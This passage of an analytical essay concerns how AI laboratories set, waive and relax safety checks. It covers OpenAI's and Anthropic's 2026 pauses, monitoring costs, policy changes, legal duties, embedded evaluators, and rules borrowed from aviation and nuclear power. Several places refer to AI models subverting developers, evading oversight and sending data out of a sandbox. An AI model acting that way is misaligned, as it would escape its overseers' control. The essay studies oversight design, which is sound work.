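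The delay applies to everyone who would have worked on that pretraining, regardless of skill. But it comes with no instructions on what to check, so its value will depend on what Anthropic does during the six weeks.

Google DeepMind's published rules from 2025 mostly cover who approves a response to danger. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the response plan, according to the rules as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong. *All the lab's AI safety plans* also records that Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* committed the company to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Rules like these govern a company's response to a dangerous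 model and are too general to settle whether one researcher may add an environment without a colleague's review.

### What the companies say it costs

The clearest running cost is OpenAI's monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass this cost on to customers. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, so its total overhead is unknown. If it monitored half of its inference (the running of trained models), the overhead would be about 10% of its inference computing.

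Other costs have come as delays or as staff taken off other work.

| Company | Measure in 2026 | Stated size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pause in RL training of its latest models for release, announced in August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Stop to training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Product engineers seconded to work mainly on security | 150 |
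| Anthropic | Delay to pretraining, announced in November | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August while it tried smaller ones, and a significant number of Astra jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first, which was sensible because the new rules would otherwise have delayed work meant to make them less necessary. In November the company acknowledged that its safety cases and demands for stronger evidence slow releases, but said they gave it more confidence in proceeding safely, according to IT之家.

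Most of these losses came from repairing systems that the companies had already put into use. Once a laboratory has rebuilt its sandboxes, checking a new job against the standard should take far less time. Monitoring is different, since the company pays for it on every run. The two weeks of lost training are therefore a poor guide to how long a procedure usually takes, and a poor argument against a ten-minute check. Neither company has said how many hours a researcher now spends on documentation or waiting for approval, which is what the researcher in the evening cares about.

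David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left in 2026, wrote in The Atlantic that the company "springs from one launch to the next" without the necessary care, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He wanted layers of redundancy so that an inevitable human error would not lead to disaster. His argument applies even if staff are careful and experienced.

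### When a company relaxes its own policy

A researcher who wants an exception has to persuade someone else, but people who work for the company usually decide whether to loosen its policy.

At OpenAI, safety staff appear to have had less power over releases than the September guidelines give them over training, where the head of safety can block a run alone. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The group can recommend anything from approving a release to requiring more tests or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

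AINews quotes a clause in the same framework that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. The Decoder reported a further condition, that the overall level of risk must not increase.

The argument for such a clause is that safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model may inconvenience honest users more than it hinders attackers. But a second unsafe system can add to the danger by being cheaper or easier to use, or by reaching more people. If several companies adopted similar clauses, each could cite another's release as a reason to lower its own requirements,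 and standards could fall step by step even if no company wanted that. OpenAI's condition about overall risk addresses this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. The Decoder noted that the new framework came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had found that all the policies it compared set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were inadequate.

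A company in that position can argue that it would achieve little by stopping alone, because less careful developers would carry on and might take the lead. Amodei made a related argument in his November essay. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that it could not build AI safely.

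The publication Transformer covered the February change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The main objection to the change is that a company most needs a commitment to stop when the race is close, because it then has the strongest reasons to accept a weak safety argument. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead covers the cases in which pausing is easy.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can still slow down without a binding pledge. But Amodei chose when the delay would begin and how long it would last, and the announcement does not oblige Anthropic to delay again. The old policy would have required a pause if the company admitted that its safeguards were inadequate, even if the chief executive thought it was the wrong time.

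Both companies now want rules that would also apply to their competitors. Amodei has proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI says its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI proposes common standards that would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but does not specify how they would be enforced. If a common rule worked, the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway would be much weaker.

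A company's revision of its policy has a wider effect than a researcher's waiver, and different people approve it. A waiver for one environment leaves the rule in place for the next, and if the environment turns out to be faulty, the laboratory may be able to go back to an earlier version of the model. A revised policy lowers the standard for every later model. There is a good argument for requiring more independent approval for the larger change, but the companies' own policies generally require less.

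### When breaking a framework breaks the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed.

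The act lets each developer decide much of what its framework contains. The developer can revise the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California therefore treats a company's decision to relax its own rules somewhat like a waiver, since the company must record and justify it, but no outside authority has to agree.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice gives companies one way to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter commits to writing, implementing and updating a safety and security framework. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but the act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,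 whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a much greater threat than California's penalty. A single $1 million fine would hardly affect Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under the Californian act and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) distinguished this document from its Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

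This distinction affects which internal rules carry legal weight. If OpenAI put the 30-minute pause in its legal framework, ignoring an alert could put the company in breach, whereas ignoring a rule that appeared only in a blog post would break company policy but would not in itself violate the framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to publish broad goals and keep its exact rules for action internal. That would give managers more freedom to grant sensible exceptions but give outsiders less to check.

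These duties fall on the company. If its framework requires someone to review every environment before training, a senior researcher who skips the review may put the company in breach, however good her environment is. Her manager's private permission would not fix this. The framework would have to allow exceptions and state who can grant them.

States have also gone to court. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approved OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's claims are allegations unless a court upholds them.

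### What outsiders can't see

The published rules describe what staff should do, but not how often they do it, how many waivers managers grant, or whether senior people get more of them. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without such figures, a low number of reported incidents could mean that the checks work well or that people have found ways around them.

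Outside evaluators may eventually learn more. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. The assessors can see some of what its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months there, partly to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers.

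Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the result falls well short of that, because only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

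OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The restrictions may be reasonable protection for trade secrets, but they cover the places where an informal waiver would be easiest to find. A manager who lets a trusted colleague skip a review is more likely to say so in a message or conversation than in a safety case.

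The publication terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Anthropic has also let METR review internal data and interview staff for a study of how fast the company develops its models, so an outside group could probably count waivers in a similar way if a laboratory agreed.

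Staff could also report skipped checks themselves, but they may not feel free to. In October, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that the firings could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees may now be less willing to tell an assessor about an unrecorded exception.

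## Which steps should bind everyone, and when may one be relaxed?

A laboratory can't check everything, and its experts' time is expensive. But it can estimate roughly whether a particular check is worth requiring. Suppose the check costs *c* each time someone does it, the work contains a fault with probability *p*, the check catches a share *d* of faults, and a fault that gets through does harm *C*. On average the check prevents harm worth *p* × *d* × *C*, so it pays for itself when

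*p* > *c* / (*dC*)

The right-hand side is the break-even fault rate. Requiring someone to do the check benefits the laboratory only if her work is faulty more often than that.

### How reliable would an expert have to be?

In an example with invented numbers, checking the new environment that the researcher wants to use tonight takes two hours of staff time and catches 80% of faults. If she only wants it for a small experiment, a fault would waste 200 hours of work, so the break-even rate is 2 / (0.8 × 200), or 1.25%, which is one environment in 80. If she adds it to a production run, a fault might take 20,000 hours of work to deal with, because people would have to trace it, repeat some of the training and address whatever the model had done in the meantime. The break-even rate then falls to 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

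The table gives the average number of hours that the check saves each time, after subtracting the two hours it takes.

| How often the environments are faulty | Small experiment (*C* = 200 hours) | Production run (*C* = 20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 1,598 |
| 1% | −0.4 | 158 |
| 0.1% | −1.8 | 14 |
| 0.01% | −2.0 | −0.4 |

A fault rate of 10% is close to the share of production environments that Anthropic flagged during its freeze, though some of those faults were probably minor. A researcher ten times as reliable would have a rate of 1%. She could reasonably skip the check for the small experiment. For the production run, the check would still save 158 hours on average, and it would stop being worthwhile only if her fault rate were below 1 in 8,000, which would make her 800 times as reliable as the researcher with a 10% rate. She could hardly prove that, because showing it from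 her record alone would take about 24,000 clean launches, each checked for faults.

Expertise is a good reason to relax a check only when little is at stake. This is awkward because laboratories give their most consequential work to their most experienced people, who are also the most likely to ask for an exemption.

An expert usually asks for a waiver when she feels sure of her work, so the laboratory needs to know how often she is wrong when she feels sure, rather than her overall fault rate. Suppose 20 of her last 1,000 environments were faulty, and she had felt sure about 882 of the 980 sound ones and 6 of the 20 faulty ones. Of the 888 environments she felt sure about, 0.68% were faulty, compared with 2% overall. Her confidence is therefore informative, and it would justify skipping the check before a small experiment. But 0.68% is still more than 50 times the break-even rate for a production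 run.

Confidence is less useful for spotting slips, because someone who has forgotten a setting feels as sure as usual. If all 20 faults had been slips, she would probably have felt sure about 18 of them, and the fault rate among all the cases she felt sure about would still be 2%.

A laboratory can measure this by having researchers record how sure they are before each check. About 240 confident cases in a row without a fault would put someone's fault rate when confident below the 1.25% threshold. No laboratory is likely to collect enough cases for the lower threshold.

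The check also has to catch faults that the expert would miss. If she only rereads her own code, she may repeat the oversight, and *d* will be much lower than 80%. A colleague or a script that opens the grader's actual inputs doesn't depend on the assumptions she made when writing the code.

### What the calculation leaves out

The two hours do not include waiting. If a delay until morning loses the team the equivalent of another 20 hours, both break-even rates rise elevenfold, to 13.75% for the experiment and about 0.14% for the production run. On these numbers, even a researcher who is wrong 10% of the time when she feels sure should start her experiment tonight and let a colleague check the environment tomorrow. A researcher should delay the production run unless she is wrong less than about once in every 730 times she feels sure.

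Checks also become less effective with repetition, so safety clutter can do much more harm than the time it takes up. If researchers begin to click through the list and it catches only 10% of faults, the break-even rate for the production run rises from 0.0125% to 0.1%.

A check can do harm if people rely on it and take less care. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, an essay on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn that documentation can turn into a ritual that reassures people without reducing risk, and that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none. Suppose that having a check raises the fault rate from *p* to *p*′, and that the check catches a share *d* of faults. The share of work that is still faulty afterwards is *p*′(1 − *d*), which is higher than it would be without the check if *p*′ is more than *p*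 / (1 − *d*). If the check catches 80% of faults, people would have to make five times as many errors to cancel its benefit. If it catches 20%, a quarter more errors would be enough. A laboratory should therefore worry more about false comfort from a vague approval than from a good automated test.

The formula's largest omission is irreversible harm. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 20,000 hours as equivalent to losing two hours for certain. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss and average over many runs, but much less so if the loss would end the company or if people outside it would suffer the harm.

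In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a former ExxonMobil engineer explains how the oil and gas industry handles such cases. Assessors often round probabilities to the nearest factor of ten and sort the severity of harm into a few broad categories. In the engineer's experience, the highest single risk that well-run companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. They would not accept the same chance of poisoning a nearby city, and they want several redundant layers of protection against harm on that scale. Mature industries do not begin an operation if they can't guarantee its safety with the required confidence.

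The engineer also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until she needs it. The leak of reasoning to graders was a hidden failure, because training carried on normally while a source of warnings may have become less reliable. The harm from such a failure includes whatever else goes wrong while the warnings are weak. A laboratory that counts only the work of fixing the setting will therefore set *C* far too low.

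Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. He takes the principle from fields such as aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He does not propose copying that number, because alignment research has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate a rate. Navaie is writing about research claims, but laboratories face the same problem in decisions about staff, because nobody knows whether a senior researcher leaves a sandbox open once in 1,000 times or once in 10,000. Where the harm could be irreversible and a check takes little time or effort, the laboratory should require the check of everyone without trying to estimate each person's error rate.

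### How pilots and reactor operators get permission to break a rule

Even a rule that binds everyone may be dangerous to follow in some situations. The rules in aviation and nuclear power include an exception for such cases.

An American pilot in command has final authority over the operation of her aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* lets her deviate from the general flight rules in "an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action", but only as far as the emergency requires, and she must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if it asks for one. If she departs from an air traffic clearance, the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) requires her to notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. She must tell them even when the emergency justifies the departure, because other aircraft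 depend on her doing what the controllers expect.

The authority comes with her role on that flight, so a more experienced pilot sitting in the cabin doesn't have it. The Bedford crew couldn't have used it to justify skipping their control check either, since they were on the ground and faced no emergency.

Federal rules give nuclear operators a similar exception. In an emergency, paragraphs 50.54(x) and (y) allow a plant to depart from its technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes both paragraphs conditions of every reactor's operating licence, so an operator who uses the exception properly is still acting within the licence.

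*Facility licensee requirements*, the matching rule for reactors under a newer part of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a departure only if the plant needs it immediately to protect public health and safety. It also requires that no permitted action offering adequate or equivalent protection be immediately apparent. A senior operator, or someone with a comparable licence, must approve the departure beforehand. For departures under 50.54(x), the Code requires the plant to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as soon as practical and within an hour at most.

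A pilot can decide alone to depart from a rule, while a reactor operator needs a senior operator's agreement. The difference probably reflects who is available and how quickly they have to act. A laboratory is usually more like a reactor control room, because colleagues are on call and most decisions can wait for a phone conversation.

The NRC's rule is less helpful on who should decide. The senior operator is only the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior staff are available, they make the decision, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the operator's agreement, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft that restated the commission's position since 1983. Some people in the industry had read the rule differently. A security-plan template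 approved by the NRC's staff required the top official to get a licensed operator's approval as well. The commission said plants could require both approvals but did not have to.

The commission's position makes clear who is accountable, but it could give the decision to someone who understands the reactor less well. A laboratory would do better to copy the stricter template. A research vice-president can take responsibility for a waiver, but someone who understands the check should also have to agree, particularly if the vice-president wants the run to start on time.

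### Exceptions when there is no emergency

The researcher has no emergency tonight. Waiting would delay her run but put nobody in danger, so neither the pilot's exception nor the operator's would cover her. Nuclear regulation has other exceptions that come closer to her case.

Sometimes a plant temporarily fails to meet a technical specification, and obeying the rule would force a shutdown with no benefit to health or safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the regulator can choose not to enforce the requirement in such cases. The plant's operator has to persuade the regulator, which didn't set the plant's schedule and doesn't lose money when it shuts down. Similarly, a researcher could ask the person responsible for a check to agree that it serves no purpose in her case. For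 example, a test for internet access adds nothing if her environment runs on a machine with no network hardware.

Another exception concerns tired workers. Nuclear plants limit working hours, and they may waive a limit only if two people make separate judgements, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. A shift manager or senior site manager must find that the waiver is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem, or to keep the site secure. A supervisor must also judge, face to face, whether the worker can work safely. A manager with a deadline may be a poor judge of that. In a laboratory, someone who asks to skip a check late in the evening has often been working all day and is more likely to make a slip.

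A tight schedule is not a sufficient reason to relax a step under any of these rules. Kroll and colleagues illustrate the risk with the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which was lost with its crew after the US Navy had removed safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, so the missing work may not have been responsible, but omitting it left the Navy with less assurance about the submarine than a full overhaul would have given.

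A laboratory can adapt these conditions fairly directly. A waiver should cover one named job and expire when that job ends, so that it doesn't become a standing exemption and contribute to drift. Someone other than the requester should grant it, after hearing why the step doesn't fit this case and what will protect against the fault instead. The record can be two or three sentences if the people who rely on the check can see it.

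Researchers should be able to stop dangerous work without waiting for approval. For example, a researcher who sees a model sending data out of its sandbox should cut the connection at once, even if network changes normally need approval. She should do no more than the emergency requires, preserve the logs, and tell the on-call team within the hour. Restarting the work can wait for the normal checks. An emergency repair to a model already in use should still need the on-call lead's approval, because the repair itself may be faulty, as Knight Capital's was when it removed its new code. Before approving the repair, the lead should make sure that someone can reverse it.

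### Procedures that experts want to use

If experts regularly ask for waivers, the procedure may be badly designed. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), the management researchers Paul Adler and Bryan Borys (not the Borys who worked with Hale) argued that whether employees resent or welcome formal procedures depends more on the kind of procedure than on the number. Enabling procedures help people do their work well and deal with problems as they come up, while coercive ones are meant to extract compliance from people whom management doesn't trust.

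They compared procedures to machines. A designer can make a machine that its operator can understand and repair, or one meant to work however little the operator knows. They identified four features of enabling procedures. People can repair the procedure when it breaks down, instead of having to hide the problem. They can see the reasoning behind each step, and how their part fits into the wider work. The procedure also has some flexibility, so a skilled person can choose a different route and know what might follow from it.

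Even a hard stop can have most of these features. Suppose the training software blocks an environment and reports only "validation failed". The researcher learns nothing, and will probably look for a way round the check. If the software instead shows her the grader input that contains reasoning text, links to an explanation, and names the person who can correct a false alarm, it still blocks the run but helps her find the fault. Adler and Borys show that a procedure can be binding without being coercive, but they offered a theory and not a trial, so their work doesn't show how many faults a more helpful design would prevent.

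Nuclear plants commonly grade their procedures into three levels, based on how closely people need to work from the document. For a continuous-use procedure, the worker keeps the document open and reads each step before carrying it out. For a reference-use procedure, she keeps it nearby and consults it when needed, but can do parts of the task from memory. For an information-use procedure, she doesn't need to have the document with her. She must comply with the procedure at every level.

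The plant generally chooses the level according to how complex the task is, how often people do it and what an error could cause, and does not lower it for senior staff. A laboratory could do the same. For example, it might require continuous use for connecting a sandbox to a production cluster, but only reference use for building an environment. An expert would then work without step-by-step instructions for most of the day, but would not be personally exempt from any procedure.

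Someone also has to keep the procedures up to date. In the second part of *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys propose a way to combine central control of rules with the knowledge of people who do the work. Their framework centres on monitoring and changing rules, whereas organisations often put most of their effort into writing and enforcing them. They say the people who must follow a rule should help write it and then discuss it regularly with their immediate supervisors, through whom they can reach the technical, safety and legal experts who know why the rule exists. They offered the framework for testing in the field.

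A laboratory's record of waivers would be a good place to start these discussions. If managers have granted the same waiver ten times in a month and nobody has found a related fault, the check probably covers cases it shouldn't. If researchers never ask for a waiver from a troublesome check, they may be bypassing it. The senior researcher is particularly useful here because she can tell the check's owner which faults it misses and which steps are obsolete. In return, she should follow the old version until the owner changes it.

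The timing of a change matters too. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds, and the bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, then collapsed when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The old assumptions might have been wrong, but just after a bad result is a poor time to decide that. If a run has just failed a check, people outside the team should decide whether to alter the check, and the run should not continue until they do.

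### Can a laboratory install a safety culture?

Some researchers think AI organisations need more than good procedures. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied how nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid avoided accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations.

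Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied their findings to AI. Such organisations treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for anything odd, keep a few people constantly aware of what the system is doing, and practise improvising together. They also let people make decisions in their own area of expertise, and let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations. Dietterich concluded that organisations should not use AI in high-risk settings where they can't work this way. His example was face recognition in police body cameras. An officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to work out whether a match is a false alarm, and it is hard to imagine a procedure that would give her that time.

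Most of the evidence for high-reliability practice comes from organisations that researchers chose for their good records, so it can't show how many others had the same habits and still suffered disasters. Aircraft carriers and power plants also repeat similar operations constantly, whereas a laboratory's methods may change several times a year. Still, a laboratory that expects to need these habits should start early, because people learn them slowly. If staff don't know what they would work on during a pause, for instance, their managers will find it harder to order one.

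Kroll and colleagues also recommend many high-reliability practices, but they warn against treating them as a product. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often think of culture as something they can install, like an operating system. In their view, a culture grows out of an organisation's history, its incentives and who has power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot succeeds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

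This warning applies to the critics OpenAI assigns to write dissent reports. In experiments, a devil's advocate has limited influence when the dissent is not sincere or when the group regards it as part of the procedure. Kroll and colleagues think critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. OpenAI's critic can at least require the team to respond. Choosing someone who really doubts the safety case would probably help more than lengthening the report.

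Although nobody can install a culture, laboratories can still take steps to build one, and Kroll and colleagues offer an example from the software industry. Site reliability engineering, a discipline for keeping large online services running, gives each service an error budget, which is the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. When a service has used up its budget, the company delays new features. Leaders can usually override this, but the culture makes an override deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

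According to the textbook on the subject, an error budget takes the politics out of these arguments. Kroll and colleagues reply that it moves the politics to an earlier stage, when leaders decide what to promise. That is still an improvement, because an engineer who wants to delay a launch can point to a number that her managers accepted before they knew which launch it would affect. But companies want reliable services for business reasons. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect only outside pressure, such as regulation, to hold the company to its commitments.

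They also reject arguments about disasters from hypothetical future AI, while MIRI's engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible case, so the two would put very different values on *C*. This difference matters a great deal for a check that would stop a laboratory's training for months, but hardly at all for a ten-minute check of whether a sandbox is closed, because attacks on real companies are harmful enough to justify the shorter check.

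### Does deference to expertise conflict with binding checks?

A laboratory that wants to imitate high-reliability organisations should let the most knowledgeable person decide but also make that person complete the same checks as everyone else, which seems contradictory.

Much of the contradiction disappears once we consider what each person knows. The senior researcher may know more than anyone about how models exploit rewards, so her colleagues should defer to her on that subject even if a vice-president disagrees. But whoever has just tested tonight's sandbox knows best whether it is closed. That may be a junior engineer with a script, and deferring to expertise here means that the senior researcher accepts the engineer's test result.

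There is also no conflict when an expert wants more caution than the rules require, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. In Dietterich's account, anybody can halt operations, including an expert. Because a mistaken halt usually does less harm than a mistaken exemption, it is reasonable to let one person stop the work but require two to skip a check.

A conflict remains when the expert has good evidence that a check is wrong. Suppose the connection test fails because her environment contains a simulated website, which the script wrongly flags as the real internet. She knows this, but the script's author is asleep. If the rule allowed no exceptions, she would lose her evening and learn to distrust the script. But if she could overrule the check alone, it would protect nobody when she was wrong about the website. The on-call engineer can settle the matter by looking at where the connection goes.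 If he can't follow her evidence, she can run the environment on an isolated copy of the model until someone else can look.

The table applies these arguments to the main types of step at a laboratory. The one-hour limit comes from the nuclear rule, and a laboratory might reasonably choose a different limit.

| Type of step | Does it bind experts? | Who may waive it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of a plain fact where a fault could be hidden or irreversible, such as whether graders see the chain of thought or a sandbox is closed | Yes, every time | On-call safety lead, for one job, after seeing evidence that something else protects against the fault | Automatic log of the result; reason for any waiver and its expiry |
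| Review that needs judgement, such as how a model might exploit a reward | Yes, but the expert chooses the method | A qualified colleague outside the project, for small isolated runs only | The expert's predictions and the reviewer's comments |
| Approval of a production run or release | Yes, including heads of research | Only the group that set the requirement, with the agreement of someone who understands the risk | Safety case, objections and the reasons for the decision |
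| Normal approval for a change, when someone must act at once to stop harm | No, if the action only stops or isolates the work | The person on the spot; on-call lead for any other emergency change | Report within an hour, then a review |
| Checks before restarting after a stop | Yes | Nobody on the affected project | Cause of the stop and evidence that it is safe to resume |
| Check before a small experiment, where faults are visible and easy to undo | No, once the expert's results justify it | The expert herself | Ordinary version history, with occasional sampling |
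| Step-by-step instructions for familiar work | No, unless the task's risk requires continuous use | The expert herself | None |
| Check that finds nothing useful and guards against no serious rare fault | No, and the laboratory should remove it for everyone | The check's owner, after consulting the people who use it | Reason for removing it |
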